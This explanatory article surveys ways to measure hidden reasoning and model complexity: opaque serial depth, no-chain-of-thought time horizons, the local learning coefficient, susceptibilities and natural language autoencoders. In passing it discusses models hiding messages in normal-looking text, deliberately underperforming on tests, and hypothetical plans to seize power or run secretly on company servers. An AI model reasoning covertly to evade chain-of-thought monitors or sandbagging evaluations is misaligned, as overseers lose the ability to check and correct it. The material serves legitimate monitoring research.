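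### A fixed rule for what is readable

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, want a rule that people can apply before a model exists. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions.

1. The model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material at that point. This includes code, images and sound as well as prose.
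2. Practically everything it can output there is a token that got its meaning from that training, or one with an agreed meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could connect the steps of an unreadable model with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back, and then present the text as readable. As a further safeguard, training must not send gradients back through the point, because that would shape its contents to suit the next layer, whether or not a person could still understand them.

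Ordinary further training can't make a point count as unreadable under this rule. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will remain. They recommend measuring legibility separately.

They also changed the rules for circuits. A gate may be any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed cap replaces the polynomial limit, which has a precise meaning only for a series of ever larger networks. The new gates can do more at once, which can reduce a circuit's depth. For example, a layer of Gemma 3 1B that multiplies 1,152 numbers by weights and adds the products has a depth of 12 in the original count but 10 under the new rules, because the first gates can multiply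 and add in one step and Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit two to a wire.

Savings like these reduce the depth of a layer with a 512-token window from 169 to 73, and that of a layer covering the whole text from 181 to 79. With 32 for the final steps, the total for Gemma 3 1B is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954, less than half the earlier total of 4,490 for the same model and readable points. Part of the reduction comes from the gates, but part comes from rearrangements the older definition would also have allowed, such as computing a normalisation factor at the same time as the sum it applies to.

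For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For the four Gemma 3 models this gives roughly 1,980, 2,790, 3,940 and 5,330. The bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand are all about 2.2 or 2.3 times as large. Within this family, then, switching between the two methods is much like switching between inches and centimetres, and the ratio between two models hardly depends on the method.

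The agreement may not extend to less conventional models. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers performs two repeated normalisations, each of which adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so hidden reasoning can hardly take place there. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and say that the longest path is 25 per cent shorter without these operations. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

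### How fast depth has grown

In openly available models, NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers, and Sheffield and colleagues found no such model that writes its reasoning in text and has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year and divide it between parameters and data in the usual proportions, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A continuous chain of thought would exceed that growth within a few steps.

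They ask developers to track and publish NLS depth, especially the greatest depth a model reaches in practice. A company that keeps its architecture secret could give the figure as a multiple of a public model's depth, provided it searches equally hard for shallow circuits in both. Otherwise, the company could make its own model look shallower just by working harder to lower that model's bound.

OpenAI has published a statement of roughly this kind. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) described concern among safety researchers over a report in The Information that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping through the same layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Sheffield and colleagues).

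If "depth" means what it does in these papers, the statement rules out anything like a continuous chain of thought over thousands of steps. It is less informative about smaller changes, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture and the statement leaves unclear how to count steps and which points are readable. A factor of two is also about what ordinary growth, by a factor of 1.22 a year, would have produced since GPT-4's release in March 2023. But Sheffield and colleagues note that open models got little deeper for most of that period, and that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. They think Astra may be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

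### A limit on hidden reasoning

Opaque serial depth describes how much hidden reasoning an architecture permits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program calculates it from a model's design alone, so a network with random weights gets the same value as a trained one of the same design. Unlike the deep-thinking ratio, the value is also the same for easy and hard texts of equal length. The value doesn't show whether a model is hiding anything or reasoning at all.

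The measure could still support the useful prediction that a model can't complete a task requiring more successive steps than its depth unless it writes some of them down. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying tasks require that many steps, because a plan to seize power or to run secretly on a company's servers would need repeated revision. They concede that some harmful acts take little serial reasoning.

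Nobody knows how many steps such a task takes. Complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't solve certain problems, including a general form of planning under uncertainty, but their results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger and don't give a number to compare with 4,490. A gate also isn't a step of reasoning in the everyday sense, since a model can use a dozen of them in succession just to add up one list. Without a way to convert gates into reasoning steps, a bound can't show that a particular plan wouldn't fit into a single token's processing. Comparing a proposed architecture with existing ones is easier, because people already have experience monitoring those.

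Reusing layers adds depth, and so more hidden computation before each token, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, notes that this doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. A model with more such computation may need fewer written steps, but he expects the same effect from making an ordinary model larger. Low depth also doesn't guarantee honest text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can in principle hide messages in text that looks normal, and the measure would count every token of that text as readable.

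Depth also doesn't measure how much a model does in parallel. A thousand copies of a model that exchange unreadable states might have no greater depth than one copy that reasons in such states for the same length of time, although together they do far more hidden work. Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring such groups by the total number of arithmetic operations that happen without passing through readable text.

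### What models solve without writing anything down

A more direct approach is to have the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought, and score its answers. Researchers can express the results in a common unit by using tasks that take people different lengths of time and finding the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solves 80 per cent of one-minute tasks, half of three-minute tasks and 20 per cent of ten-minute tasks, its time horizon without a chain of thought is three minutes.

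Engels and colleagues cite several results that suggest this ability is growing in ordinary transformers. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the NLS depth paper, found that recent models increasingly combine several facts while processing a single token. Gould and colleagues found that time horizons without a chain of thought have lengthened. Greenblatt also found that models do better at mathematics without a chain of thought if the prompt contains filler tokens, which are irrelevant to the problem.

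Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they barely lengthen the longest serial path. In Gemma 3 1B, doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to a bound on opaque serial depth of more than 4,000. A model can therefore solve more problems without writing out its reasoning while its opaque serial depth stays almost the same.

Training can have a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a model's perplexity falls after initial training. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats, so a model with a loss of 2 nats is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and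 training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which makes that text less trustworthy. NLS depth does not measure this control. In his September post, according to the translation in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), Pachocki had called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

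The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collected evidence that a model's perplexity after initial training correlates strongly with what its finished version can do without a chain of thought. Developers work hard to lower perplexity, so this suggests that hidden reasoning would keep improving even if nobody built a deeper model. But a correlation across models can't show how much of the improvement comes from depth, because larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers.

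Scores without a chain of thought are closer to what developers want to know than depth is, but they are harder to standardise. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, or may underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning it on similar problems would draw out more of its ability but might also teach it something new. The scores are also available only after the developer has paid to train the model.

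The time horizon also mixes serial with parallel work. Adding 500 separate pairs of numbers might take a person half an hour, but a circuit can add all the pairs at the same time, so the task needs no more successive operations than a single addition. A puzzle in which each step depends on the last might take the same half hour and require hundreds of successive operations. A long horizon based on tasks like the additions would be weak evidence of hidden planning. Researchers could separate the two kinds of work by using Zhang and colleagues' questions, which involve one to 30 successive updates, and asking for the answers without written reasoning.

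Researchers could use looped transformers to test whether depth itself matters, because changing the number of loops changes the depth but not the weights or the training data. They would record how many successive updates the model can handle at each depth before it has to write something down. They would first have to train the model on varying numbers of loops, because otherwise it might fail at an unfamiliar number for reasons unrelated to depth.

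## How complex the learned solution is

Opaque serial depth depends only on a model's design, so it can't distinguish a network that has memorised its training data from one of the same design that has learned a general rule. Training loss may not distinguish them either, because it can be the same for both. Storing thousands of separate cases should take more information than storing one rule, so several researchers have tried to measure how much information a trained network's weights hold.

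One way to measure the complexity of a learned solution is to see how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. If almost any small change ruins the network, describing it requires stating its weights very precisely, which takes a long message. If many changes make no difference, a rough description is enough. This message describes the network itself, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the description length of explanations of its activations.

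### The local learning coefficient

Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Training has reached a point w*, and no nearby point has a lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the region around w* in which the loss is less than ε above its minimum. A smaller tolerance gives a smaller region. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

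V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. The formula comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights can change without changing what the model computes.

Three small examples show how λ depends on the shape of the loss. In each, the minimum is at zero.

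- **The loss is w².** It stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A tolerance 100 times smaller gives a region 10 times smaller.
- **The loss is w⁴.** The length is now 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The same change in tolerance makes the region only about 3.2 times smaller.
- **The loss is (w₁w₂)², with both weights between −1 and 1.** The loss is zero along both axes, so the region is a cross whose arms become thinner as ε falls. Its area is 4√ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Lowering ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 reduces the area from 0.224 to 0.032. That is a factor of 7, compared with 10 in the first example, and the logarithm accounts for the difference.

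If the loss is a product of even powers of the weights, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights with this exponent. The loss of a real network is more complicated, but a theorem in algebraic geometry guarantees that a change of coordinates near the minimum turns it into such products. A similar rule then gives λ, with a correction for how much the new coordinates stretch the space.

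The coefficient λ also has a unit, bits per halving of the permitted error ε. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the region takes λ more bits. For a network with a coefficient of 500, each halving adds 500 bits. Stating the loss in bits instead of nats changes c but not λ.

### Why the number of weights is a poor substitute

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as w₁² + w₂² does, the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. The coefficient is then d/2 at every minimum, so counting weights is a reasonable way to measure complexity.

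Neural networks don't behave like this. The third example above is the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should always output zero. It has two weights, but its coefficient is 1/2 instead of 1. Adding a third weight in the same way leaves the coefficient at 1/2. Lau and colleagues show a related effect in deep linear networks, whose layers multiply by matrices without applying a function such as the ReLU. Among randomly generated networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, the true coefficient tended to fall as depth increased, even though deeper networks have more weights.

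The coefficient passes the rescaling test, which many measures fail. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including the rescaling of ReLU neurons and the rotation of the residual stream. Such a change can alter the volume at a given ε, but not the rate at which the volume shrinks with ε. Rescaling the weights does change older measures based on the curvature of the loss.

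However, the coefficient λ depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w, between 0 and 1, that outputs w⁸ times one function plus (1 − w⁸) times another. The first function returns its input unchanged and the second is a random lookup table. When the data come from the first function, the best weight is 1 and λ is 1/2. When they come from the lookup table, the best weight is 0 and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ hardly changes near zero. The lookup table is far more complex to write down, but this model needs less precision to implement it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that real networks may be less arbitrary, since their weights act more like a program than like a setting that blends two ready-made functions.

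### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Calculating V(ε) for a real network is hopeless, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near w* and record how much worse they are on average:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. A high temperature, meaning a low β, lets the samples spread to weights with a higher loss. The probability of sampling weights w is proportional to

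exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w*.

Without that pull, a loss of w² averages 1/(2nβ) over the samples, so the estimate is exactly 1/2 at any temperature. A loss of w⁴ averages 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. In the third example, the temperature affects the estimate even with perfect sampling. Sampling perfectly between −1 and 1 gives an estimate of about 0.31 for an nβ of 30, 0.39 for 1,000 and 0.44 for a million. The estimate approaches 0.5 this slowly because of the logarithm.

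The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step is the sum of a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w* and random noise. The researcher discards the early steps, in which the samples are still spreading out, and averages the loss over the rest.

Estimating the coefficient by sampling requires choosing the inverse temperature β, the pull γ, the step size, the batch size, and the number and length of the runs. The theoretical value of β is 1/ln n, but the other settings depend on the network. If the steps are too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or infinite. A strong pull hides the shape of the loss. A weak one may let the sampler move to a better solution, which can make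 the estimate negative, though a true coefficient never is. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can indicate a serious underestimate.

### Known answers and stages of training

Deep linear networks are the most realistic networks whose true coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues generated random ones in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks in each. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across the whole range. They remained accurate when ordinary training had found the minimum, which matters because nobody knows the exact minimum of a real network. But the researchers had to adjust the step size and run length for each size class, and the longer runs took 50,000 steps.

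For other networks, they could only check whether the estimate moved in a sensible direction. They trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish these networks as the estimate did.

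Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to detect stages in the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied the same transformer and reports that the first stage ended at step 900 of 50,000, the third at step 9,000 and the fourth at step 17,500. During the third and fourth stages, the model formed its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, for example by raising the probability of "cat" after "the cat … the".

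Singular learning theory may explain why learning happens in stages. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, and it favours solutions with a low value of nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 40. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 569 and 676, so the simple solution is favoured. With 10,000, they are 5,092 and 4,368, so the complex one is favoured. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, however, and Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) say in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that its stages have been observed but do not yet have a mature explanation.

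An informal experiment posted online in 2026 gives a reason to be careful about inferring such stages from the coefficient. It used a toy network that had to compress sparse features into two dimensions. The effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of dimensions they use, was expected to jump suddenly from about 1.81 to 2.00. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seeds, about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But with less sparse data, the network kept just two features and no jump occurred, yet the coefficient drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting.

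This is one person's experiment on one toy network, and the two settings used different data, so their amounts of drift may not be comparable. The result is still plausible because the coefficient is defined for the whole solution, so anything that changes the shape of the loss can change the coefficient, whether or not the network is forming a circuit.

### Do more complex models resist compression?

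If a network's weights hold little information, storing them at low precision should not reduce performance much. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at points between 2,000 and 90,000 steps of training. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. A rise of 0.5 nats multiplies a model's perplexity by 1.65.

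A short argument connects this number to the coefficient. Rounding places the weights on a grid with spacing h, and the grid cell around w* has a volume of about h^d. For the loss to stay within the tolerance, the cell should be no larger than the region of low loss, whose volume is about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

A model with twice the coefficient should therefore need twice as many bits per weight.

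The critical number of values rose with the estimated coefficient. Over long stretches of training, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98 or more, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues describe a straight line for the number of values, but the formula predicts one for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. The two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

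A larger problem is that both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical number of values against the training step, and the curves looked much like those plotted against the coefficient. So the coefficient may predict compressibility no better than the length of training does. Comparing models trained for the same number of steps at different learning rates would be a stronger test.

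Other kinds of damage gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding equal noise to all weights gave a more complicated one. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

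Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems behind the sampler rely on conditions that not all neural networks meet. The recommended temperature did not give stable estimates for the Pythia models, so they fixed nβ at 30, and they acknowledge that a different value would change the results. They therefore compare a model only with itself at other points in training, using the same settings, and assume that this cancels the effect of the temperature.

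The estimates are also implausibly small, at a few hundred for models with millions or billions of parameters. With a coefficient of 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula above gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but in practice language models need several bits. This doesn't refute the theory, because the formula leaves out constants and strictly applies only to very small tolerances, but it means the experiment tested a trend and not the predicted amount. The estimates may be small partly because each sampling run had only 100 or 200 steps. Even with runs this short, one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor.

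### Measuring the volume itself

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume at a chosen tolerance instead of the rate at which it shrinks. The region contains the weights reachable from the trained network in a straight line without the output distribution's average divergence from the original ever exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The divergence is measured from the trained network's own outputs, so it is zero at the starting point, and the network need not be at a minimum of the loss.

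Weighting the volume by the random distribution used to set the initial weights gives the probability that a freshly initialised network would already behave like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, this probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to a message length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

The method picks a random direction in the space of weights and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. After repeating this for many directions, it computes

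volume = (S/d) × average of r^d,

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. In two dimensions this becomes π times the average of r², as for a circle. (With the initial distribution as a weight, the calculation adds up probability along each line instead.)

The exponent magnifies small differences in r. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction in which r is 1 per cent longer contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average, so a few rare directions account for nearly all of the volume. A sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss them. The formula is correct on average over all possible samples, but a typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the outputs change slowly, using information that common training methods already collect. Large overestimates are very unlikely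 with this method, so when two versions of it disagree, the larger volume is probably more accurate. Underestimating the volume overstates the number of bits, so the figure of 39 bits per weight may be well above the true one. It also exceeds the 32 bits that a computer typically uses to store a weight.

The advantage of this method is speed. Most of their results use 100 directions, and each direction takes a few runs on a small set of texts or images, whereas Lau and colleagues needed at least 10,000 sampling steps for their linear networks.

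The results were mostly as expected. The volume around Pythia 31M shrank steadily during training, so the network's description grew longer. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting its training data. By the end of training, its volume was smaller than that of a normal classifier, even when they measured both on training images that the two classified equally well. For much of training, though, its volume was larger, so the result of comparing two networks can depend on when in training they are compared.

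Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff, so their results can be compared with estimates of the coefficient λ. For Pythia 31M, the volume shrank as if λ were half the number of weights, or about 15 million. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be in the hundreds for the same family of models. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence has fewer flat directions than the loss, or that weighting by the initial distribution cuts the flat directions off.

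The search along straight lines could also be responsible. Suppose the loss is w₁² and a second weight has no effect, so the region of low loss is a long valley. If both weights are between −1 and 1, the valley's area is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. But a line in a random direction usually leaves the valley at a distance r proportional to √ε, so r² is proportional to ε, as if λ were 1. Only lines that run almost along the valley reveal its true shape, and 100 random lines in millions of dimensions are unlikely to include one.

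Unlike the coefficient, the volume changes when a neuron is rescaled. Take a ReLU neuron with two input weights, a bias and one output weight. Multiplying the input weights and bias by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 leaves the network's function the same, but makes the plain volume 100 times larger. Weighting by the initial distribution doesn't remove this dependence, but the scale then comes from how the network was initialised rather than from an arbitrary choice by the person measuring it.

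### Tilting the training data

The coefficient and the volume each give a single number for a whole network. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantity for individual components, called susceptibility. It measures how a component's expected contribution to the loss would change if the training data shifted slightly. The name comes from physics, where susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

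Let φ be the rise in loss when the weights of one attention head change and all other weights keep their trained values. Averaging φ over nearby weights and multiplying by nβ gives a local learning coefficient for that head alone. Now mix a small share h of new data, such as computer code, into the training data. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of the average of φ as h increases from zero),

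which works out as

χ = −Cov(φ, L_new − L),

where L_new is the loss on the new data and L is the loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The second formula needs samples only from the original data, so researchers can measure the response to many kinds of new data without sampling again for each.

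The new data can be a single token in its context. Suppose that in three samples of a head's weights, the overall loss rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats, while the loss on one token exceeds the average loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 nats. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02 square nats. Damage to this head raises the loss on this token more than the average loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict. Baker and colleagues apply this interpretation after subtracting each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, so the sign depends on which tokens are in the sample. Unlike activation patching, the method changes weights, and only by amounts that keep the loss low.

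They computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had detected stages, producing a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer. The first pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in one layer and 99 per cent in the other. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. The second accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. It did so in all four versions of the model, which they had trained from different random starts.

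Three of the four researchers had already helped identify this circuit in earlier studies of the same model, so they could compare their results with a known answer. The results also agreed across four training runs, which is more than many measures achieve. But the susceptibilities barely correlated with the change in each token's loss when the researchers removed a head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but it could also mean that either susceptibilities or head removal is a poor guide to what a head does for a particular token.

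Wang and colleagues tracked the susceptibilities through training and found a previously unnoticed structure, in which spaces, line breaks and similar tokens separated from the rest. They link this structure to counting such tokens. The separation between kinds of token was slight at step 900 and grew quickly over the next two stages, so the susceptibilities depend on what the model has learned as well as on the text.

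### Spectroscopy and the clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to shining light on a molecule. A molecule absorbs strongly only at certain frequencies, which depend on how its atoms can vibrate, so a chemist can infer its structure from the pattern of absorption. Each token in its context corresponds to a beam of light, and the susceptibilities of all the heads correspond to the molecule's response. Regularities in the text, such as the tendency of a closing bracket to follow an opening one, correspond to the ways the molecule can vibrate. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the model should respond to them in similar ways.

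Gordon and colleagues looked for such groups by measuring the response of Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens in context. They linked each token to those with the most similar responses, then searched for sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters, most of which a person could describe. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for emphasis, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" were together. The model therefore seems to respond to a token's role as well as to the token itself.

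About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders for the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the model they were studying, and they warn against making too much of the match rate. Tokens from the same cluster also had similar responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but random sets of tokens did not.

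The number 510 depends on how many neighbours each token has and on how isolated a set must be to count as a cluster, so, like the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, it is not a count of what the model knows. When Gordon and colleagues ran the search on larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, though larger models presumably respond to more regularities. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances between responses become noisier. Susceptibilities also require separate sampling for every component, and nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model. Researchers at one organisation, Timaeus, were involved in all the published studies of coefficients and susceptibilities described here, so independent replication would be valuable.

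### Checking susceptibilities in a trained agent

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, applied the method to a small agent that learns by trial and error. The agent is a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese quickly. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible. Instead of using new text, they made particular starting positions more common.

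In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner 40 per cent of the time and in a random place otherwise. The mouse typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random without using what it saw, then headed for the corner, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The local learning coefficient rose sharply at each transition. During the third phase, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but the coefficient and the susceptibilities declined. Elliott and colleagues infer that training was still simplifying how the network produced the same behaviour.

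The susceptibilities also led to a prediction about training. In the first phase, when the mouse still ignored its surroundings, a small set of starting positions stood out from similar ones. These had the cheese next to the corner and the mouse on the adjoining wall. Elliott and colleagues suspected that such positions help the mouse discover the third phase, so they removed them from training. Only 67 of 100 runs then reached the third phase, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed other positions and 96 of 105 when they removed none.

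In a further set of runs, Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese at random every time, so no compass direction had an advantage. Yet in 79 per cent of 101 runs, the susceptibilities singled out one or two directions, such as the cases where the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese. The directions varied from run to run. To check whether this difference was real, the researchers steered the agent by changing its activations. On average, the agent was harder to steer away from those directions than from the others. Those directions also had the lowest regret when the researchers sampled nearby weights, but this check is less independent because the susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampling.

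## Descriptions in words instead of numbers

With susceptibilities and sparse autoencoders, a person or a language model still has to say what each cluster or dictionary entry stands for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes a single activation and returns a few short snippets of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

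### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps.

1. Record an activation. The original model reads some text, and the researchers take its residual stream at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through. They scale this list of numbers to a length of 1.
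2. Describe it. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description. At one place in the prompt, the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the list of numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbaliser then writes up to about 500 tokens.
3. Rebuild it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and nothing else. A learned conversion turns its state at the last token into a rebuilt activation.
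4. Correct both copies. The error is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns from the gradient of this error. Gradients can't pass through written text, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions with a smaller error more likely.

Unaltered copies of the model make a poor starting point because the verbaliser, which was never trained on a middle-layer activation in place of a token, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and describe what a language model would probably be attending to where each passage stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

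The first descriptions therefore imitate guesses made by a model that saw the text but never the activation. This is close to what the thermometer essay objected to. The main training then rewards reconstruction instead of resemblance to those guesses, although a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable language.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

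FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, on the same scale as R². An NLA typically scores 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries. The finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated score 0.6 to 0.8.

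The score has a true zero, and rotating the residual stream would not change it. But it measures how well the verbaliser and the reconstructor work together over many activations, not whether any individual sentence is true. Descriptions learned from guesses about the text already reach roughly half of the final score, so much of the information to be reconstructed must be fairly obvious, such as topic and style.

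False statements can even help. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage doesn't mention. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, and the reconstructor isn't given the passage, so training doesn't penalise the mistake as such. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an irrelevant one. These average differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. During training, the reconstruction score rose while the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

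Readers have some basis for trusting certain claims more than others. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. However, a judge model established this by comparing claims with the passage, and a passage doesn't show whether the model was planning a rhyme or suspecting a trick. Claims of that kind are the reason to train an NLA.

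The two copies might also develop a private code, in which word choice carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time. It fell a good deal when they removed contradictions or cut a description to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove ordinary content.

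### Are the descriptions informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they expected an activation to contain, and ran them throughout the training of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Descriptions became more useful on these tests as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test. This NLA had the lowest reconstruction score of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests, so the score can't be used to rank NLAs built for different models.

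A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that a description keeps information from the activation, but not that it adds information beyond the text. Better evidence comes from cases where a description led to a discovery that someone could confirm by other means.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian at points well before the word "vodka" in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples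 in the training data.

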